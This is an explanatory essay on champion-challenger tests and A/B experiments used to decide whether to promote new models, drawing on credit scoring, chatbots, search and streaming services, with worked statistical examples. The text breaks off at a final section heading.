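# Champion-challenger tests and A/B experiments as the criterion for promoting models

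## Replacing a model that is already in use

Banks use models to estimate how likely applicants are to stop repaying a loan, search engines use them to rank results, and chatbot companies use them to write replies. When someone builds a newer version, the organization has to decide whether to promote it, which means giving it the live traffic or accounts that the current model handles. Lenders call the current model the champion and a candidate replacement the challenger, and they try the challenger on a small share of real cases. Technology companies mostly run A/B tests, in which software randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and analysts compare the two groups. Both procedures base much of the decision on measured results, and the people who build, sell and check models disagree about how much weight those results should have.

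### A credit score and a chatbot

A lender that accepts applicants above a certain credit score must find the equivalent cut-off on a newer score before switching to it, because the same number may not mean the same risk on both scales. *Implementing a New Credit Score in Lender Strategies* (2020), a guide from the score developer VantageScore, gives an example in which an old cut-off of 675 becomes 665 because 25.5% of the population falls at or below each cut-off.

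The lender then scores everybody with both models. For most people, typically 80 to 90% by VantageScore's figures, the two scores lead to the same decision, so promoting the new model changes nothing. Some of the rest pass under the old score and fail under the new one. Turning them away may lose good business, but it adds no credit risk, and the lender can look up how similar people repaid. Others fail under the old score and pass under the new one. The lender has no repayment records of its own for this group because it turned them away, and it can only get those records by lending to them. VantageScore advises accepting those who missed the old cut-off by no more than 10 points, waiting until enough of them have a repayment history, and then accepting the next 10 points. This can take a long time, since VantageScore measures default rates on a lender's own accounts by counting bankruptcies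 and written-off debts over 24 months. Although it sells scores, VantageScore does not treat the default rate as the only criterion, and also has the lender's model governance, compliance and fair-lending staff review the change.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly replaced the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, the team deployed eight further versions. For each one, it randomly assigned users to the new or the current model, typically with 10% of traffic on each, and compared the groups' engagement breadth and depth over seven days. Breadth is roughly how regularly the average user turned up during the week, and depth is how much people engaged, averaged over those who engaged at all. The fourteenth version raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%,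 while the twelfth raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements.

The lender waits up to two years for a number close to what it cares about, which is money lost on bad loans. The chatbot team gets a precise number in a week, but that number is much less closely tied to anything the user would care about.

### Stored data, silent running, live users

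A new model has usually first been through offline evaluation, meaning tests on stored data or fixed tasks before real users see it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a typical sequence at Microsoft for Copilot, which suggests code edits while a programmer types. The engineers save a copy of the model every 100 training steps and run each copy on 19 hand-picked cases, chosen largely from failures they had seen before. The promising copies go on to four larger benchmarks, then to team members and other human evaluators, and only those that pass every stage reach an A/B test. OpenAI uses much the same order for ChatGPT. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists offline evaluations, hands-on checks by experienced staff, safety tests, and then an A/B test on a small number of users. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree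 with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.)

Offline tests cost little and expose no users to a bad candidate, but they don't include users' reactions. One of the Copilot benchmarks tries to approximate these by telling a language model whether the programmer accepted an earlier suggestion and asking it to judge the new one in that light. The result is still a guess about what a programmer would do. Such guesses can be wrong, as they were for Meta's twelfth version. The team's scoring model, trained to imitate human preferences, picked the new version's replies over the old version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, well above the 50 to 65% typical of successful versions, but live engagement did not improve. The same kind of comparison on prompts from internal testers gave only 43.7%, so the two results together gave a warning.

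A shadow test comes closer to real conditions. The new model runs beside the old one on live requests. As AWS's *Shadow tests* (documentation for Amazon's cloud service) explains, only the old model's answers go back to the application, while the operator logs or discards the new model's. The operator learns whether the new model is fast enough, whether it crashes, and how often it disagrees with the old one. But the test doesn't show how people would react to the new model's answers, because the application never uses them. Similarly, a lender that scores every applicant with both models but still decides by the old one knows whose decision would change, but doesn't yet know whether the newly accepted applicants would repay.

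In a live test, the new model's outputs reach real people. Because those outputs might be worse, experimenters usually start with a small share of traffic. *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, by Microsoft's experimentation team, recommends starting at 1% and moving to 5% and then 10%. Starting with a small group limits the damage, but small harms can go undetected. Each increase in traffic makes smaller harms detectable.

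### What random assignment buys

When users are assigned at random to the old or new model, the two groups differ only by chance in things like how keen they are on chatbots, their age and how the news affects them. A difference in outcomes larger than chance would plausibly produce can therefore be attributed to the model. If a company instead offers its new chatbot to whoever asks for it, these people may use it more than everyone else uses the old one because they were probably keen on chatbots already. If it switches everybody over on a Monday and compares usage with the week before, a holiday or a big news story in one of the weeks could explain the difference.

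An A/B experiment only works if the groups differ in nothing but the change under test. In the Copilot experiments, the engineers held every other setting constant and checked that each group had received its intended share of users, since a lopsided split is a sign that the assignment has gone wrong. Most companies randomly assign each user to one version. For Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes assigning each conversation separately in most experiments, so a student may get version A in one conversation and version B in the next. This yields many more data points, but it presumably makes an effect that builds up in a student over weeks almost undetectable, because the same student gets both versions.

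Suppose 10,000 people use each version of the chatbot, and the company counts how many come back the following week. With the old version, 4,000 return (40.0%), and with the new one, 4,150 return (41.5%). The estimated average effect is the difference, 1.5 percentage points. Companies often report it as a relative lift, here 41.5/40.0 − 1, or 3.75%, which sounds bigger but is the same result.

The result of an A/B test is an average, so it doesn't show how many users the new version gained and how many it lost. A net gain of 150 returning users could mean that the new version won over 150 people and put off nobody, or that it won over 650 and drove away 500.

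How much of the 1.5 points might be luck? The standard error, which measures how far such a difference typically strays from the truth by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.400\times0.600}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.415\times0.585}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0069,$$

or about 0.7 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives the usual 95% confidence interval, from about 0.1 to 2.9 points. An analyst who computed intervals this way in many experiments would capture the true effect in about 95% of them. This one excludes zero, if only just, so the analyst calls the result statistically significant. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −2.8 to 5.8 points, and the company could rule out neither a sizeable gain nor a sizeable loss. It would be a mistake to read that second result as "no difference". The Copilot engineers make the same point about their own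 tests, and they hold back a model when the results are too uncertain to rule out harm.

A false positive is a significant result where no real effect exists. At the usual threshold, about one test in twenty would show a significant difference even if the new model were exactly as good as the old one. Microsoft's experimenters saw what looked very much like a false positive when they changed how the Edge browser stores some data internally. The change should not have affected users, but a key engagement metric got worse with a p-value of 0.01. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the change did nothing.) No other metric moved in a way that could explain this result. The experimenters then checked whether the same two groups had already differed before the experiment began.

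The one-in-twenty chance of a false positive applies to each metric, and experimenters rarely look at only one. With twenty unrelated metrics and a model that changes nothing, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testing many candidate models raises the chance of a false positive in the same way. The Copilot engineers acknowledge that they calculate each p-value without adjusting for this. Users dismissed 10.06% fewer suggestions with their model that merged three functions into one, but the result was no longer significant after they applied the Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

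### The measure and the thing measured

Statistics can help determine whether a metric really changed, but not whether it was worth changing. A business metric is a measured quantity that stands for the organization's success, such as profit per account, retention (the share of users who keep coming back) or time spent. It is often also a proxy, used because people can't directly measure what they want. For example, a company that wants a useful chatbot can't observe usefulness, so it counts returning users. It reasonably assumes that people come back to things that help them, but they also come back to things that flatter them or that they find hard to stop using.

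The standard worry about proxies comes from central banking. In the early 1970s several central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country picked the measure that had tracked national income most reliably until then. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of Goodhart's conference paper, covers the troubles of British monetary policy after a change of system in 1971 and, beyond that, aims only to draw some lessons for other countries. In a later account, which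 a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is broader than Goodhart's own and comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, since many measures remain useful for years as targets. A more careful statement is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make decisions in order to raise it. How quickly and in what way this happens depends on the case. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways it can happen.

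Developers can use user reactions to train a chat model before they use them to test it. They first train the model to imitate example answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, they adjust the chat model by reinforcement learning to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Some companies also train on the behavior of ordinary users. OpenAI included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal in an April 2025 update, and Nie and colleagues chose some of their training examples by predicting whether a user would carry on chatting within ten minutes. When such a model enters an A/B test that counts thumbs or continued chatting, its developers have already trained it, in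 part, to score well on that test.

### Who disagrees with whom

Online experimenters and many lenders would use live results to decide whether to promote a model, within preset limits on how much other metrics may worsen. *Adaptive Control*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, explains that lenders do this because only real transactions can show whether a challenger is better or worse than the champion. A winning challenger becomes the new champion, and the search for the next challenger begins. Bank validators, who check models built by others, accept live results as evidence but require more than a win before they approve a replacement. Critics of using live tests to promote models argue that an organization that keeps whichever version scores higher, month after month, is optimizing its models for a flawed proxy, even if every test was sound.

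## The case for letting live experiments decide

Experimenters give two main reasons for letting a live test decide which model to promote. Models that do better on stored data often do no better with real users, and people who know a product well are poor judges of which changes will improve it. Technology companies have published enough of their own results to check both claims.

### Better on stored data, no better with users

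*Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) reported that the travel website Booking.com had hundreds of machine-learned models and had validated all of them in randomized experiments on live users. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) used such experiments to check whether models with better offline results also had better live results. It compared 46 models in pairs, each consisting of a model that had already succeeded in a randomized trial and a new candidate for the same job.

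For each pair, they measured how much better the new model did on stored data. For classifiers they used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For ranking models they used the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 when the right item comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. They then compared this gain with the change in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book, when both models ran live. Pairs with larger offline gains did not tend to show larger business gains. Data Science Central, a trade website, gives the correlation as −0.1, about what two unrelated sets of numbers would produce.

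With only 23 pairs, though, a 90% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.44 to 0.26 by the usual approximation, so the study could easily have missed a weak positive relationship. Every older model in the study was already a success, so the result is about refining good models. An offline test may still be able to distinguish a good model from a broken one, and Booking.com keeps its offline tests for roughly that purpose, as a health check.

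Bernardi and colleagues suggest several explanations for the missing gains. There may be no more money to make from a feature, however good its model gets. The two models may agree about most people, so that hardly anyone sees a difference. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides explaining the paper, gives an example in which the old model is right 80% of the time and the new one corrects half of its mistakes but makes new ones in 5% of cases, so the two differ in only about 15% of cases. Booking.com's experimenters therefore compare results only among people for whom the models disagree. The new model may also have become better at the wrong thing, such as attracting clicks that never turn into bookings. Or its predictions may be so accurate that people find them creepy.

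Speed matters too. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its service by about 30%, the share of visitors who booked fell by about 0.5%. A larger model might predict better and still lose money because it takes longer to answer, and an accuracy score computed on stored data would not show the loss.

Pinterest ran into the same gap more recently with models that predict whether someone who sees an advertisement will buy. According to daily.dev's *Bridging the Gap*, a summary of the engineers' account, the new models cut prediction error on stored data by 20 to 45%, but the A/B tests came out neutral or negative. Some of the most useful inputs existed in the training logs but not in the live system. The live system also mixed numerical descriptions of users and images produced by different versions of the model. sysdesign-wiki's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) adds that this mixing hurt the more complex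 models most, and that even correct predictions can fail to lower what advertisers pay per sale. *Applying Deep Learning to Airbnb Search* (Haldar and colleagues, 2019) reports that Airbnb's first neural network for ranking homes left bookings unchanged, and that the team's failed attempts outnumbered its successes.

At Amazon, by contrast, the best offline metrics agreed closely with live experiments on product search. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models*, compared 114 pairs of ranking models on live traffic. They used interleaving, which merges two models' results into one list and credits each model with what people buy from its results. The best offline metrics agreed with the live result in 97% of the 101 pairs that had a statistically significant winner. Over all 114 pairs, the highest agreement was 94%.

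The two findings can be reconciled, partly because the studies asked different questions. Wang and colleagues asked only which model was better, whereas the Booking.com team asked whether larger offline gains went with larger business gains. Amazon's best offline metrics also counted whether the products that customers had bought appeared near the top of the list, and the live metric was the number of units bought, so the two measured nearly the same thing. When Wang and colleagues replaced actual purchases with estimated purchase probabilities, agreement on the clear cases dropped to between 66 and 78%, which they could discover only by running the live comparisons. A team can't know whether its offline metric predicts live results until it has checked in this way, but it can then reasonably use the metric to reject most weak candidates, which is valuable because live traffic is scarce.

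### Most ideas fail

Instead of running an offline test or a live experiment, an organization could ask its most experienced people. Ron Kohavi, who spent years running experiments at Microsoft, has long argued that such people have a bad record of predicting what will work. Teams build features because they believe in them, but *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. The paper also quotes Regis Hadiaris of the lender Quicken Loans, who, after five years of running tests, could guess the result only about 33% of the time.

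Rates at other companies are lower. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected these figures:

| Organization | Ideas that succeeded | Share of significant wins that are probably false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

These figures are rough, as Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer acknowledge, because companies count success differently. Google's began as the share of roughly 12,000 experiments in 2009 that led to a business change, while Netflix's comes from a remark that the company considers 90% of what it tries to be wrong. The figures also cover all kinds of product changes, not just new models. Seven of the eight versions that Meta's chatbot team deployed were improvements, but the team was counting finished versions that it had already compared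 offline. Still, every company in the table succeeded well under half the time with ideas that somebody there thought worth building.

People also overlook good ideas. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of their book on experiments, describe a simple change to ad titles on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that sat untried for months. When the company tested it, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant harm to the main measures of user experience. The increase set off an alarm meant to catch errors such as double billing, and the team repeated the experiment several times before believing the result. People don't always know which changes need watching, either. According to *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, a post by the company, experiments quite often raise or lower revenue by 1%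 unintentionally, so Bing prefers to test everything.

Intuition does badly here because the effect that decides the matter may be one that even an experienced engineer can't see. An engineer can read a few dozen answers from a new model and form an opinion about them, but the deciding effect may be a half-percent change in how often people come back, averaged over millions of people who use the product for reasons the engineer has never thought of.

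The success rates are limited as evidence against experts because the companies count success by their own metrics. The rates show that experts can't predict which ideas will move a metric, but not that they are equally bad at judging whether a change is good for users. An expert who dislikes a winning change may have noticed something the metric leaves out. Experimenters would reply that someone who can't predict a change's measurable effects hasn't earned much trust about its unmeasurable ones. That seems fair as a general presumption, but it is weaker when the expert can point to a particular harm.

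Low success rates should also make experimenters more suspicious of their own wins. The last column of the table shows why. Suppose that Bing tests 1,000 ideas, of which 150 really help and 850 do nothing. With 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the size the test was designed for), it finds 120 of the good ones. At the usual threshold, 5% of the useless ideas give a significant result, half of them in the good direction, which adds about 21 false wins. So 21 of 141 wins, or 15%, come from changes that do nothing. In general, if a share $\pi$ of ideas does nothing, $\alpha$ is the chance that such an idea wins anyway (here 0.025) and $1-\beta$ is the power, the false share is

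$$\frac{\alpha\pi}{\alpha\pi+(1-\beta)(1-\pi)}.$$

The share of significant wins that are false rises sharply when a test has too few users. At 20% power and Airbnb's success rate, it would be 59%. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer criticize a published test in which a new web page supposedly raised sales by 337%. Twelve of 75 visitors bought something on the new page, against 3 of 82 on the old one. To detect even a 10% improvement reliably, the site would have needed nearly 42,000 visitors in each group. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi says that Airbnb's search team requires a p-value below 0.01 and repeats any experiment that lands between 0.01 and 0.10.

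### Choosing what to count: the Bing bug

A live test can't decide anything until somebody defines what counts as better. Experimenters call this definition the overall evaluation criterion (OEC), which is the single metric, or weighted combination of metrics, that an experiment is meant to improve. Sometimes the choice is easy. Microsoft tested six designs for a box on its property website that sent visitors to partner sites for a fee. The OEC was revenue per user, which few people would dispute because the fees were the site's main source of income. The best design raised revenue per user by almost 10%.

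Search is harder, as a bug in one Bing experiment showed. The bug gave users very poor search results, yet distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives judged progress partly by the company's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the broken version appeared to be a great success by the measures closest to their goals. People searched more because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements had become more useful relative to the results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, takes more money for a while and then loses its customers.

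To find a better criterion, they split the number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Only distinct queries count, so a quick repeat of the same search isn't counted twice.

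An experiment can't tell Bing anything about users per month, because the experimenters themselves decide how many people go into each group.

Queries per session is harder to interpret. A good search engine should lower it, since people who want a quick answer would rather type one query than three. But the number also falls when people give up after one attempt. Kohavi and colleagues would reduce it only if users finish what they came to do, which is hard to observe.

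This leaves sessions per user, which they made a key component of Bing's OEC, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. As an invented example, suppose the average user of the working version has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. With worse results, the same user might have 9.5 sessions with 2.4 queries in each, or 22.8 in total. Someone who counted only total queries would promote the worse version because they rose by 14%, while someone who counted sessions per user would reject it because they fell by 5%.

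The team still wanted to raise revenue, but without hurting engagement measures such as sessions per user. Kohavi and colleagues recommend that an organization derive its OEC from the lifetime value of a customer, then look for something measurable within a few weeks that moves with it. They assume that a better experience will eventually bring in more users as well, which the same experiment can't test. Sessions per user is a better guide than total queries for a tool that people use to get something done, but it may not suit a product that people can find hard to put down. It can also be hard to measure precisely, because the confidence intervals for several of Bing's key metrics don't narrow as an experiment runs longer.

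### Spotify's rule for several metrics

A single OEC can't give conflicting results. But Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, point out that designing one takes long research and broad agreement, that a large company may be too varied for one to suffice, and that a complicated formula leaves experimenters unsure what their results mean. The music service Spotify, where the three work, uses several separate metrics and a fixed rule for combining them. Without such a rule, according to a Spotify blog post with the same title as the paper, each team decides case by case what to make of results in which some metrics improve and others get worse.

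Spotify sorts its metrics into four kinds. Success metrics are those the team hopes to improve. Guardrail metrics need not improve but must not get worse by more than a set amount, the non-inferiority margin. Deterioration metrics trigger a veto if they clearly get worse, and every success and guardrail metric also counts as one. Quality metrics check the experiment itself, for instance whether each group received its intended share of users or whether the groups differed before the experiment began.

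Each kind has its own null hypothesis, the claim that the data must contradict for the test to be significant. Let δ be the new version's true average effect on a metric, signed so that higher is better, and let m be the margin.

| Metric | Null hypothesis | Alternative | Condition for promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | δ ≤ 0 | δ > 0 | Significant for at least one |
| Guardrail | δ ≤ −m | δ > −m | Significant for every one |
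| Deterioration | δ ≥ 0 | δ < 0 | Significant for none |
| Quality | The experiment is sound | Something is wrong with it | Significant for none |

The rule recommends promotion if and only if all four conditions hold. In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music, so that is the success metric. Minutes of podcasts is a guardrail, in case people merely switch from podcasts to music. Both also count as deterioration metrics, along with the share of users whose app crashes. The quality check is whether users were split as planned.

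A guardrail test blocks a new version unless the team shows that any loss is smaller than a set margin, while a deterioration test blocks it only if there is clear evidence of a loss. Suppose the margin for podcasts is 1%. If the experiment is so small that the true effect could be anything from −3% to +3%, the new version passes the deterioration test but fails the guardrail test, because the team hasn't ruled out a loss larger than 1%. In a very large experiment, the plausible range might be −0.7% to −0.3%. The new version then passes the guardrail test but fails the deterioration test, because the whole range is below zero. A version that passes both tests can still have a small loss that the experiment can't distinguish from zero, and such losses can add up over many launches.

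### Why guardrails need more users

The rule combines many tests, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive. This raises the overall risk of a false positive for success metrics, because a significant improvement in any one of them is enough. Spotify therefore applies the Bonferroni correction to them, dividing the 5% by the number of success metrics.

Guardrails don't need this correction. A version that really cuts podcast listening by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing the podcast test by luck, and it must also pass every other guardrail, so adding guardrails can only reduce its chance of promotion. Analysts who still divide the 5% among the guardrails, as many would out of habit, make each test stricter for no benefit and stop more good models.

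What guardrails do increase is the risk of rejecting a good version, since every additional test is another chance to fail. Take one success metric and four guardrails, and design each test for 80% power, the industry's usual standard. Now test a truly good model, which improves the success metric by the amount the team planned for and does no harm to anything else. It has an 80% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is

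$$0.8^5\approx 0.33.$$

The rule would wrongly reject a winning model two times out of three. Schultzberg and colleagues put the chance of passing ten guardrails alone below 11%. A team that hasn't done this arithmetic will see good models fail and may well conclude that it has too many guardrails, when the problem is that its experiments have too few users.

The remedy is to give each test more power. If $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of rejecting a good model and $G$ the number of guardrails, each test needs power of

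$$1-\frac{\beta}{G+1}.$$

With $\beta=0.2$ and four guardrails, this comes to 96%. If the five metrics are independent, the chance that they all pass is 0.96⁵, or about 0.82, slightly above the 80% the team wanted. Independence is close to the worst case, because metrics that rise and fall together tend to pass together. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that the corrected design achieves at least the intended power however the metrics are related.

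For a one-sided test at the 5% level, raising power from 80 to 96% takes almost 1.9 times as many users. Deterioration and quality tests raise the required power slightly further, because each can wrongly block a good model. If the combined chance of this is 1%, the required power in this example rises only from 96.0 to 96.2%, a difference Spotify regards as negligible.

The rule produces a recommendation, and Spotify accepts that the rule sometimes doesn't fit, for example when a decision depends partly on circumstances outside the experiment. But for most launches the company prefers a rule that anyone can apply without being a statistician. At least as important, a team that commits to its metrics before the test can't search afterwards for one that happened to improve.

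### What the experimenters concede

Schultzberg and colleagues' proofs hold for any set of metrics, including bad ones, so they limit only how often a company will promote a model that fails by the metrics it chose. Kohavi and colleagues have the same reservation. They write that experiments can evaluate ideas objectively provided people agree on the OEC, and they warn against criteria that a team can easily improve by doing something obviously bad for the business. Teams can also misread the movement of a good metric. *A Dirty Dozen* (2017), by experimenters at Microsoft, lists twelve ways this happens, some of which could have cost the company millions of dollars.

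Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, show how easily a sensible metric can mislead. A search engine might count a query as successful if the user clicks on a result and stays there for more than 30 seconds. That works for many searches, but somebody who types "time in Rome Italy" wants to see the time at the top of the page and leave. If the engineers display the time there, people click less and the metric falls, so a team that promotes changes by this metric would reject the improvement.

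Dmitriev and Wu describe how Bing tests proposed metrics against past experiments that people have labeled as good or bad for users. Analysts check whether a metric would have moved in the right direction in those experiments. To assign the labels, the person who ran the experiment and a panel of specialists review user studies, feedback and any other evidence they can find. They don't rely only on existing metrics, because that would favor the measures they are trying to improve on. They also don't base the labels on whether Bing launched the change, since it launched some changes only as steps toward something else and ran other experiments purely to learn. Labeling is slow and expensive, and because the panel picks experiments that seem interesting, Dmitriev and Wu advise checking any new metric on a random sample too.

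So experts are still needed to check the metric. The experimenters' best defense of this arrangement is that a panel can spend weeks deciding whether a few dozen past changes were good for people, and the company can then apply what it learned to thousands of launches that no panel would have time to review. But the panel can only correct a metric for failures that somebody has noticed. Bing's engineers could see that the buggy results were bad. If the bug had made the results only slightly worse, queries and revenue might still have gone up, and the change could have been mistaken for an improvement.

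## How lenders test a challenger against a champion

Lenders ran controlled tests on live accounts before the web existed. These tests are harder to interpret than most A/B tests because repayment results arrive slowly and are missing for rejected applicants.

### From mailed offers to adaptive control

FICO started in 1956 as Fair, Isaac. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of the company, dates its first scorecards to the late 1950s. A scorecard gives an applicant points for facts on the application form. The company worked out the weights statistically from a lender's old files. Early scorecards largely reproduced the lender's past choices, according to *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007), but they also sorted applicants by their odds of repaying. The lender could then approve as many people as before with fewer defaults, or approve more people with the same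 default rate.

By the 1980s American banks were mailing credit card offers by the million. They chose the recipients with rules that dropped anybody who failed a single condition. Fair, Isaac's PreScore replaced the rules with a score based on credit bureau records, so a bank could raise or lower its threshold and try different ways of accepting people. Mail suits experiments because the sender decides who gets which offer and can send two versions to similar people.

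Fair, Isaac also sold software for managing lenders' existing accounts. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* dates its TRIAD system to the mid-1980s. TRIAD is an adaptive control system, which means it runs champion-challenger tests. In a 1997 filing, Fair, Isaac listed adaptive control among its tools and described lenders using its systems at every stage from the first mailing to debt collection.

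Capital One built its whole business on such tests. It was Signet Bank's card division until it became independent in November 1994. At about that time, an analyst quoted in American Banker's *Balance-Transfer Pioneers Racing the Copycats* expected it to run about 5,700 tests in a year, compared with 335 at Signet six years earlier. A later American Banker article, *Capital One Fanaticism Works*, put the total at about 140,000 tests in five years, on anything from fees to collection methods. Capital One's *1998 Annual Report* credits this approach with making it one of the world's largest card issuers, with 16.7 million customers. The company's growth is weak evidence for testing, though, because it was also spending far more on marketing than Signet had.

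### A score and a strategy

A credit score ranks people by risk, and a strategy turns the ranking into decisions, such as whom to approve, how much to lend and at what price. Nolan (2008) points out in *Implementing a competing limit increase challenger strategy to a retail-banking segment* that a score adds no value until a strategy does this. FICO uses "champion" to mean all the business rules and models behind a decision. A challenger may therefore use the champion's score with a lower cut-off, or a new score with the old rules.

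A lender that changes the score and the strategy at once won't know which change made the difference. To test only the score, it can choose the new cut-off so that the same share of applicants passes, as VantageScore does in its example. The two groups then differ only in which applicants get loans. To test only the strategy, it keeps the score and changes one rule.

A lender can learn more from past data about a new score than about a new strategy. If it has kept old applications and their outcomes, it can work out what the new score would have been for each applicant and check how well those scores would have predicted the outcomes. FICO agreed terms for releasing past values of its newer Score 10T so that American mortgage lenders could make this comparison. But suppose a bank wants to raise some customers' credit limits from $2,000 to $4,000. Its records show how these customers behaved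 with a limit of $2,000. With the higher limit, some would borrow more and pay more interest, some would borrow more than they could repay, and some wouldn't change their borrowing. The bank can guess the proportions from customers who already have higher limits, but it gave them those limits because they looked safer.

The best argument for testing on real accounts is that a strategy changes what customers do, and the old data come from customers who were subject to a different strategy. FICO's *How to Get Started with Adaptive Control* adds that a lender that keeps testing can also notice when its champion is becoming less effective, or when customers' behavior has changed in a way nobody had spotted.

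### Running the test

The lender usually simulates a challenger on past data first to decide whether to test it live. It then randomly assigns a small share of accounts to the challenger, typically under 10% according to FICO. For example, FICO suggests trying a new credit-limit offer on 10% of customers and a new collections strategy on another 10%, while the other 80% stay on the champion.

A/B tests can also use uneven splits and more than two versions. Meta gave its new chatbot models about 10% of traffic, and Microsoft tested six designs at once. FICO therefore overstates the contrast with champion-challenger tests when it says that A/B tests usually split traffic in half and compare only two versions. But a small challenger group does make differences harder to measure. A lender that splits its accounts 90 to 10 needs about 2.8 times as many accounts in total as with an even split to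 measure a difference equally well. Lenders accept this to limit the damage from a bad challenger.

Nolan describes a test at a South African bank that had been reviewing the overdraft limits on its cheque accounts only once a year. The challenger strategy calculated higher limits from customers' risk scores and the money passing through their accounts. The bank chose a random sample of customers with fairly low risk, an appetite for credit and the means to repay. It then tracked risk, response to the offer, retention and revenue. If the challenger won, the bank would extend it to the other customers who met these criteria.

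If 4% of the 1,000 customers in the sample defaulted, the bank would see about 40 defaults, give or take 6 by chance, so it could detect only a large rise in risk. Because the bank picked its sample from promising customers, a win would be evidence for raising limits within that group, but not for all customers.

At the end of the test, the lender compares the two groups' profit and losses and promotes the challenger if it shows a clear gain, though a bank must also satisfy its supervisors and comply with fair-lending law. Jennings, then FICO's research chief, writes in *In a changing market, use decision strategies to learn* that in practice it is "never as simple as the challenger beats the champion". Jennings recommends testing some challengers that are unlike current practice, even if they will probably lose, because a lender that tests only small variations learns only about people and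 terms it already knows well.

### When the winner depends on the price of a default

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan. The champion approves 6,000 of them, of whom 4% default. The challenger approves 6,500, of whom 4.2% default. A good loan earns $300, and the lender isn't sure whether a default costs it $4,000 or $5,000.

| Per 10,000 applicants | Champion | Challenger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
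| Approved | 6,000 | 6,500 | +500 |
| Defaults | 240 | 273 | +33 |
| Good loans | 5,760 | 6,227 | +467 |
| Profit at $4,000 per default | $768,000 | $776,100 | +$8,100 |
| Profit at $5,000 per default | $528,000 | $503,100 | −$24,900 |

The lender should promote the challenger if each default costs $4,000 and keep the champion if each costs $5,000. The choice changes at about $4,245, so it depends on an accounting estimate of the cost per default.

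The overall default rate rises by only 0.2 points, which sounds harmless. But if the challenger approves everyone the champion does plus 500 more, those 500 people account for all 33 extra defaults, a default rate of 6.6%. A loan breaks even when its chance of default is

$$\frac{300}{300+L},$$

where $L$ is the loss on a default. This is 7.0% when $L$ is $4,000 and 5.7% when it is $5,000. The extra loans fall between the two.

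So far the example has treated the default rates as known. In a real test they vary by chance, even if the true rates are exactly 4% and 4.2%. The standard deviation of the number of defaults among the challenger's 6,500 loans is

$$\sqrt{6{,}500\times0.042\times0.958}\approx 16.$$

Each additional default replaces a $300 gain with a $4,000 loss, so 16 more or fewer defaults change the profit by about $70,000, far more than either difference in the table. The champion's profit varies almost as much. If the lender gave each strategy its own 10,000 applicants, the standard error of the difference in profit would be about $96,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $8,100, the lender would need roughly 11 million applicants in each group.

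A lender can do much better by looking only at the applicants on whom the strategies disagree, here the extra 500, as Booking.com does with its models. Turning them away earns nothing, so the lender only has to find out whether lending to them makes money. The standard deviation for 500 such loans is about $24,000, and the lender would need some 34,000 of them, drawn from about 680,000 applicants, to have the same 80% chance. That is still a lot, so a small lender may have to accept that it can't tell two similar strategies apart.

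### Defaults come late

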